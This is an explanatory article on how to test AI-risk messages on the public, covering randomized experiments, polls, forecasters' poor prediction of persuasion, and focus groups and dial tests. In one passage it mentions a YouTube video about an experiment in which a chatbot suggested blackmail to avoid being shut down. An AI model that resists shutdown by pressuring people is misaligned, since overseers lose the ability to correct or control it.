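# Testing AI Risk Messages on the Public: What Has Been Compared and What a Sound Test Requires

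## What a controlled message test is

A controlled message test is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, ask everyone the same question afterwards, and compare the answers. Companies use the method to test web pages, hospitals to test appointment reminders, and political campaigns to test advertisements. It works just as well for AI risk messages, which are the texts, images, talks and videos people use to warn non-specialists that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm. Many of these messages concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

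### Who addresses the public, and to what end

For about a decade, donors worried about existential risk from AI spent their money mainly on persuading elite institutions. The movement has recently turned to mass audiences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, has funded 30 projects that make content about AI safety, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays YouTube creators to cover the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies how AI systems can evade human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress the following January, according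 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

These communicators want different things from an audience. Some first need attention. The videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Hank Green, the science presenter whose SciShow channel carried an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told reporters that he wants viewers to understand the technology better. He leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wrote its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to make concern about the most severe risks easier to voice. ControlAI uses its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, to seek support for a ban on developing superintelligent AI (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every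 mental task). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants people to act by contacting their representatives and pledging to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too.

A message can succeed at one of these aims and fail at the rest. Millions of people may watch a video without changing their opinions. So testers have to decide beforehand what the message is for.

A message test also cannot show whether a message is true, since a false message may persuade as well as a true one. For example, it cannot resolve the dispute among experts over the danger AI poses to humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. The experts who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, however, rank extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

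A test can help resolve disagreements like the one over *Do not accept*, a film and website that MIRI had launched by November 2026. They present the conduct of AI companies as terms of service the public has supposedly agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the film would convince newcomers, arguing that it leaves superintelligence undefined and appeals to what people love without explaining why AI threatens it. Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, thought the film seemed fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Both views are plausible, and arguing further will not settle which is right.

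### An invented example

Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether a reasoned explanation persuades people better than an emotional one. It writes two explanations of equal length. Explanation A describes what people would lose if a superintelligent AI killed everyone. Explanation B describes how such a system could escape its makers' control. The group recruits 1,000 adults, and a computer randomly assigns 500 to read Explanation A and 500 to read Explanation B. Everyone then answers yes or no to whether governments should prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Among the readers of Explanation A, 240 (48%) say yes, compared with 270 (54%) of the readers of Explanation B.

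This is an A/B test, a comparison in which chance decides which of two versions each person sees. The UK government likens the method to a randomised controlled trial, the standard test for a new medicine, in its guidance page *A/B testing* (2020). Each group of 500 is called an arm, and the shuffle is called random assignment. The treatment effect is the average difference a message causes in people's answers. Here, the estimated effect of Explanation B compared with Explanation A is six percentage points.

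Six points in favour of Explanation B would not tell the group whether either text did better than silence. For that it needs a control group, an arm that sees no message or an irrelevant one and so shows what people would have answered anyway. If 50% of a control group said yes, Explanation B would have raised support by four points and Explanation A would have lowered it by two. (Web designers often use the word differently. In the British guidance the "control" is simply the version of the page already in use.)

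In an experiment, respondents say what they think about a policy, and the researcher works out the text's effect by comparing groups. Researchers distrust the answers people give when asked directly whether a text changed their minds. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, says that people may answer inaccurately or untruthfully when asked how some information affects their support for a policy.

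### Why random assignment lets the message take the credit

If a reader answers yes after reading Explanation B, nobody can observe whether she would have answered yes after reading Explanation A instead, because she cannot unread Explanation B. *Why Randomize?*, an introduction from J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, calls the answer she would have given the counterfactual. Researchers have to infer it from other people's answers.

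The political scientists Gerber and Green (2012), in *Causal Inference and Experimentation*, a chapter of their textbook on field experiments, set the problem out in a notation that fits the example well. Write Yᵢ(A) for the answer person *i* would give after Explanation A and Yᵢ(B) for the answer after Explanation B, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The effect on that person of reading B instead of A is

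τᵢ = Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A),

and one of the two terms is always missing. The average treatment effect is the sum of all the τᵢ divided by the number of people. That average equals the mean of everyone's Yᵢ(B) minus the mean of everyone's Yᵢ(A), and this small piece of algebra is what rescues the researcher. No one can see both answers for any single person, but a random half of the sample gives a fair estimate of the first mean and the remaining half a fair estimate of the second.

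If we could see both answers for all 1,000 people, we might find that 420 would answer yes whichever text they read, 400 would answer no whichever they read, 120 would say yes only after Explanation B, and 60 would say yes only after Explanation A. The average treatment effect is (120 − 60) / 1,000, or six points. A shuffle that split each of these four groups evenly between the texts would produce the 48% and 54% above. The wording affects 180 people's answers, three times as many as the six-point average suggests, because the two groups it affects move in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

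Without random assignment, the same six-point gap could appear even if neither text changed anyone's mind, simply because different people chose each one. Suppose the group puts both texts on its website and lets visitors choose. Of the visitors who were already worried about AI, 70% favour a prohibition; of the others, 30% do. Worried visitors like detailed reasons, so they make up 60% of those who pick Explanation B and only 45% of those who pick Explanation A. Support is then 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 54% among readers of Explanation B and 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 30% = 48% among readers of Explanation A.

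Random assignment removes this problem because a person's worries no longer influence which text that person reads. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, a pollster's account of such experiments, says that the version people see must not depend on their earlier answers or any other personal characteristic. Random assignment also protects against differences in traits that nobody thought to measure. A researcher who compares self-selected groups can adjust for age or education, but must still assume that the groups were alike in everything left out, and J-PAL points out that no one can check this assumption.

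The remaining differences between randomly formed groups are due to luck. J-PAL explains in its guidance for researchers that such groups are never identical but become more alike as they get larger. If 20 people, ten of them worried, are divided at random into two groups of ten, at least seven of the worried people end up in the same group nearly one time in five. If 1,000 people, 500 of them worried, are divided into two equal groups, an imbalance that large in proportion practically never occurs. In about two out of three such divisions, the groups' shares of worried people differ by roughly three percentage points or less, so luck could still account for part of a six-point gap.

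### Why an opinion poll is a different thing

A poll is easy to mistake for a message test because both question large numbers of people and rely on chance, but they use chance for different purposes. A poll depends on random sampling, in which a researcher draws people from a population so that the group resembles the whole, as Collins explains in *Random assignment*. A message test depends on random assignment, in which the researcher divides the people already in a study into comparable groups. The test can yield a sound comparison even among volunteers who don't resemble the nation, although the effect may differ for everyone else.

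FLI's survey of October 2025 is a good example of a poll. Bryson Gillette, the firm that carried it out, describes the method in its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, roughly 1 divided by the square root of 2,000. This margin covers only random sampling error.

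According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible". On superhuman AI, 64% chose one of two cautious answers, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates: 30% said that no one should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

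The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the poll with a public call for a prohibition. In the announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI president Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%. That figure is poorly supported, because Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as content for superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business processes or at full speed.

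The poll gives a campaigner little help with wording. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) rated the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. That is the share who accept the reason when a pollster presents it, and many of them may have opposed superhuman AI already, so the figure doesn't show whether a campaign about extinction would change anyone's mind. The other five risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so the six barely differ even as reasons.

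Bryson Gillette scored the poll's respondents on their knowledge of what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 79% rated extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Teaching people about AI may make them more cautious, but this comparison can't show that it does, because respondents weren't randomly assigned their level of knowledge. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not. And people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development. To measure the effect of teaching, a researcher would have to teach a randomly chosen half of the sample and then question everyone.

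Before the survey's questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a description that was similar to a message. It said that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman systems, that proponents promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Every respondent read it, so the answers cannot show how it affected opinion. If the firm had left out the critics' warning for 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, it could have measured the effect of that warning by comparing their answers with everyone else's.

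A poll still helps in planning a test, because it shows how far support could rise. With 73% already in favour of heavy regulation, no message could raise support by more than 27 points, and 12 of those points would have to come from opponents.

### Kinds of evidence that go by the name of testing

Campaigners may say they have "tested" a message after anything from a chat with a stranger to a large experiment. *Choose evaluation methods*, part of the UK government's guidance on digital health products, groups methods by the questions they answer. The same approach helps sort message tests.

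| Kind of evidence | What happens | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Experienced communicators choose the wording | What do they expect to work? |
| Conversation | Someone explains the risk to a few people and watches how they react | Which words puzzle or interest these listeners? |
| Focus group | A moderator leads a small group through a draft | How do people interpret the draft, and what do they object to? |
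| Ranking survey, such as MaxDiff | People pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets | Which messages do people find compelling? |
| Before-and-after survey | The same people answer, see the message and answer again | Did their answers change over that time? |
| Randomized survey experiment | Chance decides which message each respondent sees | How far does the message change answers in a survey? |
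| Field experiment | Chance decides which message people meet in ordinary life | What does the message change outside a survey? |

The before-and-after survey is the easiest of these to confuse with a controlled test, since it also shows people a message and measures something afterwards. Salganik's *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, distinguishes experiments in this loose sense from randomized controlled experiments. The British guidance page *Before-and-after study* (2020) illustrates the design's weakness with a mental health app. Some people with depression recover without treatment, so the app may not be the reason its users improved. A control group would show how much change to expect without the app.

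Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of creators in Berkeley that his video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title may well have caused the increase, but YouTube may also have begun to recommend the video more widely for some other reason, or AI may have been more in the news by then. No one knows how many views the old title would have drawn over the same weeks. If Spartz had shown each title to a random half of viewers during the same days, the difference in clicks would have estimated the treatment effect on attention. He would have needed to ask viewers a separate question to learn whether "murder" left them better informed or more worried.

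## Choosing messages by intuition, and how well it predicts persuasion

Spartz had a view count to go by, but many people who write AI risk messages have only their own sense of what a stranger will find clear or convincing. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024), by the LessWrong user jemist, criticises several attempts to explain AI risk to laypeople and offers rewrites. ("Yud" is short for Eliezer Yudkowsky.) jemist based the advice on instinct and on conversations with people less involved in the rationalist community around LessWrong. jemist had not "rigorously A/B tested messaging" and trusted the rewrites even less than the criticisms.

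### Three faults and their rewrites

jemist's general complaint is that writers shorten an argument without asking how much of it a newcomer can take in. Some leave an expert's concepts as they are. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a research group's collection of short summaries, the argument "powerful black boxes" starts from the way developers build AI. They make it by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors", so they don't understand the mechanisms inside. jemist expected most people to know each of these words and still miss the point. In the rewrite, a computer learns to produce certain outputs, nobody tells it how, and often nobody knows why it behaves as it does.

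Other writers keep a detail that distracts readers. A friend of jemist's made a poster for the campaign group PauseAI about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable at many different tasks. The poster contrasted a narrow AI, which learns chess by playing chess, with an AGI, which invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. This confused jemist's partner, who thought it meant that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. The revised poster shows three narrow systems, for chess, chemistry and coding, beside one general system that does many tasks.

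The third fault is wording that no longer sounds human. jemist's example is a picture caption that accompanies AI Impacts' "second species argument", the idea that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities and that AI could come to dominate humans in the same way. The caption, which appears in full in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, begins "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice". It then describes humans controlling the orangutan with complex systems of tools and coordination, and ends with the question of whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans.

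In jemist's version, chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but people are more intelligent and therefore more powerful, and can destroy the chimpanzees' habitats or put them in zoos. It ends with the question "Are chimps better off because a more intelligent species than them exists?" jemist chose chimpanzees because they are less strange and more closely related to us, and wanted a question that did not require readers to imagine apes inventing people. The comparison is a little unfair to the original, because jemist quoted the caption without its phrase about tools and coordination, which explains what "control" means.

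### What the readers thought

Readers who commented on the post did not agree that the chimpanzee version was better. One preferred the original question because it leads straight to the thought that people may be inventing something that will have power over them. Another thought people might object that orangutans cannot invent humans, and that breaking the question into steps might help. A third agreed with that objection and would have said the same about chimpanzees, believing that the evolution of humans from apes is no evidence of how AI will turn out.

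They also disagreed about single words. jemist had also asked the chatbot Claude to rewrite the black-box argument, and judged its second step worse than the human one. A commenter thought Claude's second step was better because it avoided "output", a programming term that an average reader may not know in this sense.

A drama teacher and trivia host then asked whom jemist meant by a layperson. The teacher dealt regularly with roughly 100 people and thought perhaps ten of them would understand the new examples if they spent 20 seconds on them, while the rest would learn nothing. One reply accepted the figure and guessed that those ten would have more influence on the future than most people. Another called reaching the other 90% "extremely ambitious" and doubted that logical arguments can reliably convince so many.

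These readers judged the same text with different audiences in mind, so some of them may not have disagreed about the text. Others wanted a different argument. One suggested dropping self-improving AI, which is hard to explain, and instead warning people that a dictator with AI servants would no longer need to keep any subordinates happy. The comments gave jemist a good list of things to try but no way to choose among them.

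### Why few people ran tests

For a long time, advocates rarely had a mass audience on which to test AI risk messages. Donors who focused on elites put hundreds of millions of dollars into that effort, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and their money helped sympathetic people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and government agencies. Someone who needs to persuade a few dozen officials can meet them one by one, and a group that small is not enough for a useful experiment.

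Many in the field also had misgivings about addressing the public at all, fearing that poor outreach would discredit their concerns or attract the wrong kind of mass attention. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a page of answers for newcomers, describes the AI alignment community (people working to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) as historically very cautious, "possibly too much so". It argues that caution makes less sense now that the public is already hearing about AI.

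The recent turn to mass audiences has brought in people and money on a larger scale. The Berkeley event where Spartz spoke ended an eight-week fellowship for experienced online creators, who had to devote 60% of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month through its programme funding such content.

Forum readers gave free feedback. AI Impacts invited people to respond to its ten arguments in comments and polls, though it also ran a survey, which jemist cites. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader asked why anyone would test a message there and whether the makers had a focus group or a target audience in mind.

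The voting on LessWrong illustrates this reader's worry. Forum members were surprised that "expert opinion" ranked as the least compelling of the ten arguments. One explained that it is an argument for people who are not well informed about the subject, and that for everyone else it amounts to an appeal to authority. Most of the public is not well informed about the subject. The vote doesn't show whether the argument works well on newcomers, so a writer who followed it might discard an argument that does.

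People looking for proper tests found little. In April 2023, Kyriacos (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?* Kyriacos wanted to know which messages people remember, which get their attention, which improve their feelings about a topic, what they associate with a message, and which lead them to act. One person answered and pointed to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation.

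A LessWrong post asked the same question under the title *Does anyone know who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?* One reply recommended Robert Miles, who had made educational videos on the subject for more than four years. The replier thought Miles had surely learned a lot from them, but didn't know of anywhere he had written it down. The reply also mentioned a test by Vael Gates and Collin Burns on machine-learning researchers, not the public. The thin response reflects only what was visible in 2023, and organisations may have run tests without sharing the results.

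More people now test messages, but the field still has no shared collection of results. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026) argues that AI safety lacks a counterpart to Climate Outreach, a British body that turns audience research into free messaging guidance, although the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers, has recently tested some messages. Writers also still rely on their own judgement to critique one another's prose. Linch (2026) complains that many lay arguments for AI risk sound like science fiction or lean on insider jargon, and wrote a new essay to avoid this. Linch says the essay still contains needless details, having found no way to make it entertaining without them.

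### How well political professionals predict persuasion

jemist recommends a mental exercise for writers: imagine that the explanation has worked, then imagine what the reader would say when asked to summarise it. This asks the writer to predict another person's reaction, and researchers can check such predictions. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, ran the most thorough check on people who write political messages for a living.

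The researchers first measured the messages' actual effects on opinion. They collected 172 messages on 21 political issues, each a couple of sentences long. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reproduces two of them, both on legalising marijuana. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalisation would increase demand and drug-related crime. The Marijuana Policy Project, a campaign group, argued that governments could spend the money now used for arrests on better things, such as testing neglected rape kits. In an online survey of 23,167 Americans, participants saw either one message or none, then gave their opinion on the issue. Most must have done this for several issues, since the survey yielded 67,215 observations.

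The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages would work. The practitioners made 22,763 predictions, about 15 each, and the laypeople made 63,442, about three each. Of the practitioners, 65% had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages.

Both groups predicted the measured effects barely better than chance. Someone guessing which of two messages is more persuasive would be right half the time. Self-declared experts on an issue and the most experienced practitioners did no better than the others. Broockman and colleagues found nothing in the practitioners' careers, sources of information or demographics that meaningfully explained who predicted well.

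Laypeople did make one mistake that practitioners avoided: they thought the public much easier to persuade than it is. After the researchers allowed for this, practitioners had no meaningful advantage left. To see why the adjustment matters, write *fⱼ* for the effect a forecaster predicts for message *j*, *eⱼ* for its real effect, and f̄ and ē for the averages of each over *n* messages. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between prediction and reality, and it splits into two parts:

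(1/n) Σ (fⱼ − eⱼ)² = (f̄ − ē)² + (1/n) Σ [(fⱼ − f̄) − (eⱼ − ē)]².

The first part on the right is the error about messages in general, and the second is the error about how messages differ. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. Ann predicts 11, 12 and 13, and Ben predicts 3, 2 and 1. Ann's average squared error is 100 and Ben's is only about 2.7, so Ben looks far more accurate. But Ann would choose the best message, and Ben would choose the worst. A campaigner choosing among several drafts needs to predict the differences between them accurately, as Ann does.

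Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners' predictions also disagreed with one another. The categories political scientists usually apply to advertisements, such as positive or negative tone, don't predict success either. Stafford suspects that campaign staff, who tend to be young, cosmopolitan and very political, mistake what works on themselves for what works on swing voters.

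Some of the shortfall may come from noisy measurements. The survey averaged fewer than 400 observations per message, so the estimated effects were partly luck, which pushes even a good forecaster's score towards chance. The practitioners were also 72% Democrats and only 11% Republicans. Still, neither limitation gives campaigners much reason to trust a colleague's intuition.

Commercial advertising offers weaker evidence in the same direction. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) examined more than 1,000 advertisements that a Fortune 500 company ran over 12 months, and used each one's budget as a sign of marketers' confidence in it. The correlation between budget and clicks was only 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between budget and cost per purchase was 0.21, so the better-funded advertisements were, if anything, slightly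 more expensive per sale. Marketers have other reasons to fund an advertisement than confidence in its wording, so budgets are only a rough measure of that confidence.

### The curse of knowledge

Experts may predict badly because they know too much. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber coined the term "curse of knowledge" for people's inability to ignore what they know when they predict the judgements of those who don't know it. In their experiment, one group of participants forecast companies' earnings from past financial data. A second group saw the same data and the actual earnings, and could earn money by correctly estimating the first group's forecasts. Their estimates still leaned towards the actual earnings. When they traded with one another in a market, the bias shrank by about half.

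The curse of knowledge describes the trouble with AI vocabulary well. Jeffrey Ladish told the creators in Berkeley that it took him some time to learn how to discuss extinction with people outside AI safety circles. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes his examples of terms that mean nothing to them: "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) and "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that have come to pursue goals of their own). A writer who uses such terms every day can easily forget having had to learn them. jemist's first fault, the concept that nobody adapted for newcomers, looks like the same problem.

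Surplus knowledge explains much less about persuasion. If it were the main obstacle, laypeople would have predicted better than practitioners in the study by Broockman and colleagues, but they did not. Belonging to the audience did not help people predict its reactions either. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025) asked 795 people to predict how 60 news articles on climate change would affect readers with different views. Advocates of climate action expected no change among sceptics, while sceptics expected the articles to make fellow sceptics more sceptical.

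The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics and randomly assigned two-thirds of them to read one of the 60 articles and the rest to read about something else, such as space exploration. The climate articles raised belief in climate change by more than 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical sceptic past roughly 8% of the others. Sceptics had predicted this no better than anyone else. Overall, neither support for climate policies nor donations rose. A campaigner who asks a friend from the target audience "would this convince people like you?" may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. It is far more useful if the friend reports that a sentence makes no sense, because that requires no prediction.

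Tohidi and colleagues also found that people can wrongly expect that sceptics cannot be persuaded. This error could itself do harm, because people who make it may stop addressing sceptics. Similarly, communicators could stop discussing extinction risk from AI if they decide, without testing, that the public will never take it seriously.

### Studies in which experts did better

Experts have forecast more accurately than laypeople in other studies. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (Dimant, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier experiment on 4,931 Republicans and Democrats in the United States. That experiment compared seven messages in favour of wearing masks with a neutral baseline. The messages appealed, for example, to patriotic duty, scientific evidence and the revival of the economy. None of them detectably changed attitudes, intentions, or people's willingness to sign or share a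 pledge.

The 1,034 forecasters each made 56 predictions, covering every message's effect on four outcomes in each party. A correct prediction earned them a ticket in a raffle for $50 gift cards. Academics and behavioural science practitioners had clearly smaller squared errors than laypeople. Every group overestimated the messages' effects, especially on Democrats.

But the real effects were so close to zero that a forecaster who predicted "no difference" all 56 times would have scored almost perfectly. The experts were more accurate because they expected smaller effects, which makes them more like Ben than Ann. The average of everyone's predictions had a correlation of −0.03 with the 56 measured effects, so the combined views of a thousand people gave no guidance on which message to use. However, all seven messages had roughly no effect, which left little difference between them to predict.

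The same people knew fairly well what Republicans and Democrats already thought about masks, but had very little idea how a message would change those opinions. When Dimant and colleagues asked them to predict the attitudes and behaviour of participants who had seen only the baseline message, their averaged forecasts correlated with the results at 0.82. A campaigner who knows an audience's opinions well may easily assume that they can also predict how a message will change those opinions.

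The best evidence that expertise helps people predict persuasion comes from Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*. They collected 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people about ways to reduce Americans' partisan hostility and their support for undemocratic practices and political violence. An experiment with 32,059 participants had tested the 75 effects being forecast. Academics and practitioners both predicted the results better than the public did. Academics correctly identified more of the interventions that failed, while practitioners identified more of those that worked and were better at picking the most effective ones.

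General pessimism cannot explain this result, since someone who expected everything to fail would have identified no successes. The result is in tension with the finding that political practitioners predicted barely better than chance. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Two short arguments for the same policy are very similar, whereas programmes for reducing partisan hostility can take entirely different approaches, which gives experts more information to judge by. If so, judgement is more useful for discarding bad ideas early than for choosing between two finished drafts.

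### How far this applies to AI risk

None of these forecasts concerned AI, but the finding about experience is the one most likely to apply to it. Political practitioners write persuasive messages for a living, on issues they know, yet their experience did not measurably improve their predictions. Most people who write about AI risk have less practice at persuasion and are further removed from their audience, so there is little reason to expect them to predict better.

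Intuition may fail less badly with messages about AI. Americans have heard arguments about marijuana for decades, and any adult can follow both of the messages quoted above. Superintelligence is unfamiliar, and drafts about it differ enormously in how much an outsider can understand. A sensible editor can probably tell that a text full of terms like "mesa-optimizer" will fail. That makes AI an easier subject for intuition than marijuana, but only when some of the drafts are unclear. Choosing between clear drafts means judging, for example, whether readers find a chimpanzee in a zoo more worrying than an orangutan with a stick, and experienced practitioners did little better than guess on questions of that sort.

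Researchers could test how well AI communicators predict which messages persuade. Before a randomized experiment on, say, AI Impacts' ten arguments, they would ask people who write such material to rank the ten by how much each will change readers' views. Ten arguments make 45 pairs. Someone who ranks them at random will put about half of these pairs in the right order, while someone who gets 36 right (80%) probably has good enough judgment to help choose messages. Random error in the measured effects would put some of the closest pairs in the wrong order, so even an excellent judge would get fewer than 45 right. Collecting the forecasts would add almost nothing to the cost of an experiment already planned.

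## What conversations and focus groups can and cannot show

Listeners who are bad at predicting what persuades people can still say where an explanation confuses them. In 2025, Palisade Research, Jeffrey Ladish's nonprofit, held about 65 sessions in which staff explained AI to small groups of outsiders and noted what confused them.

### Palisade's 65 sessions

Palisade paid the participants. Some were locals, mostly college students, who came to its office. Staff found others through survey sites and met them on Zoom. The staff usually prepared a few points to explain or a metaphor to try, and often slides. Participants could interrupt with questions or objections, and the staff were willing to depart from the plan in response. The staff then revised the material to address what people had misunderstood and tried it on a new group.

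After about 15 sessions, the staff had a good sense of which ideas listeners needed to understand first. From then on, keeping to the planned order usually cleared up confusion faster than departing from it. The later sessions were often closer to a talk, with most sentences worded in advance. For only about three of the 65 sessions, Palisade invited especially interested groups back and discussed whatever they asked about.

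The aim was to learn what people already believe about AI and which evidence surprises them, so that Palisade Research could make videos that answer common misconceptions. Palisade launched a video project and a YouTube channel in February 2026. Viewers can't ask questions during a video, so its makers need to know the likely ones beforehand.

Conversation is well suited to finding problems that a questionnaire's writer has not thought to ask about. One confused partner was enough to reveal that jemist's friend had drawn a misleading poster about chess. Washington State's *Focus groups*, a guide for public agencies, recommends small groups for finding the "why" behind people's feedback and emotions that surveys often miss.

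### How many listeners it takes to find a problem

Suppose a phrase confuses 20% of the public, and a communicator tries it on ten people drawn at random. Each has an 80% chance of understanding it, so the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The confusion therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. In general, a problem that affects a share *p* of the population appears at least once among *n* listeners with probability

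1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of the public confused | Chance of seeing it among 5 listeners | Among 10 | Among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

Common problems show up quickly, so even a very cheap round of conversations is worth having. But the formula assumes that everyone who is confused says so. If half of them keep quiet, only 10% of people will report a phrase that confuses 20%, and the chance of catching it among ten listeners falls from 89% to 65%.

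A phrase can still confuse many people even if ten listeners all seem to understand it. If a phrase confuses 26% of the public, ten random listeners will all understand it about 5% of the time. The count of listeners who understood must also restart after each revision, because the new wording may cause new confusion. Palisade was right to test revisions on new people, since anyone who had heard the earlier version would already know what the staff meant.

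### Why the same ten people cannot pick a winner

Now suppose six of the ten prefer version A of an explanation to version B. The 95% interval for the share of the population that prefers A is about 26% to 88%. If the true share were 26%, a group of ten would give A six or more votes only 2.5% of the time, and six or fewer votes would be equally rare if the share were 88%. The vote is compatible with any share in between, including a large majority for B. Even when the public is evenly divided, about three in four groups of ten will favor one version by at least six to four.

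More listeners would narrow the interval, but counting preferences still would not measure a text's effect, because people may like a text that doesn't change their opinions. There is also no control group.

The interval also assumes that the listeners are a random sample, which friends and students are not. Friends of someone who works on AI safety have probably picked up some of the vocabulary already. Students are young, and young adults differ from the public in ways that are hard to correct for, since they are less trusting than average on one question about AI and more trusting on another. Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, compared with 27% of all adults. But YouGov (2026) found that 22% of adults under 30 trust AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% overall. Young adults are also more likely to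 say that they use AI and understand it well, according to CBS News (2026), so older adults may not follow an explanation that works on students.

Politeness distorts the answers too. Few people like to tell a friendly presenter that the talk was unconvincing, especially when the presenter is paying them. A presenter who asks "did that make sense?" will hear yes too often. Asking listeners to explain the argument in their own words is safer, because a polite person who has misunderstood will still get it wrong.

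The presenter also gains practice. By the sixtieth session, a member of staff has answered the same questions dozens of times and knows where to slow down. If the later groups understood more than the early ones, the reason may be the revised slides, the practised delivery, or both. A recording would hold the delivery constant.

Finally, members of a group influence one another. *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, a blog post by the message-testing firm Engagious, warns that one or two dominant voices can sway or silence the others. This does limited harm when the aim is to find misunderstandings, because one person's question is enough to reveal one. It does much more harm when the group votes on which version is better. If four people follow the first confident speaker in choosing version A and a fifth chooses it independently, the six votes represent only two independent judgements.

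### Engagious's dial tests

Engagious recommends the dial test, a focus group whose members turn a dial to record their reactions to a script or video moment by moment. Each person scores what is being said from 0 to 100, for agreement or for liking. Equipment reads every dial once a second, and the moderator writes the group's average beside each sentence of the script and can ask about the places where it jumped or fell. Dialsmith, which sells dial testing, points out that the method should reduce groupthink because people give their scores privately. It protects less against groupthink in the discussion afterwards, where everyone hears everyone else.

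Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests on AI risk. The firm held the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script started with present-day problems such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals for government, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

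Engagious learned a good deal that a writer could use. The claim that AI makes people dumber was unconvincing in July because AI users didn't believe it was making *them* dumber, although people did worry about children. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaigner can prepare answers to these objections without knowing exactly how many people hold them.

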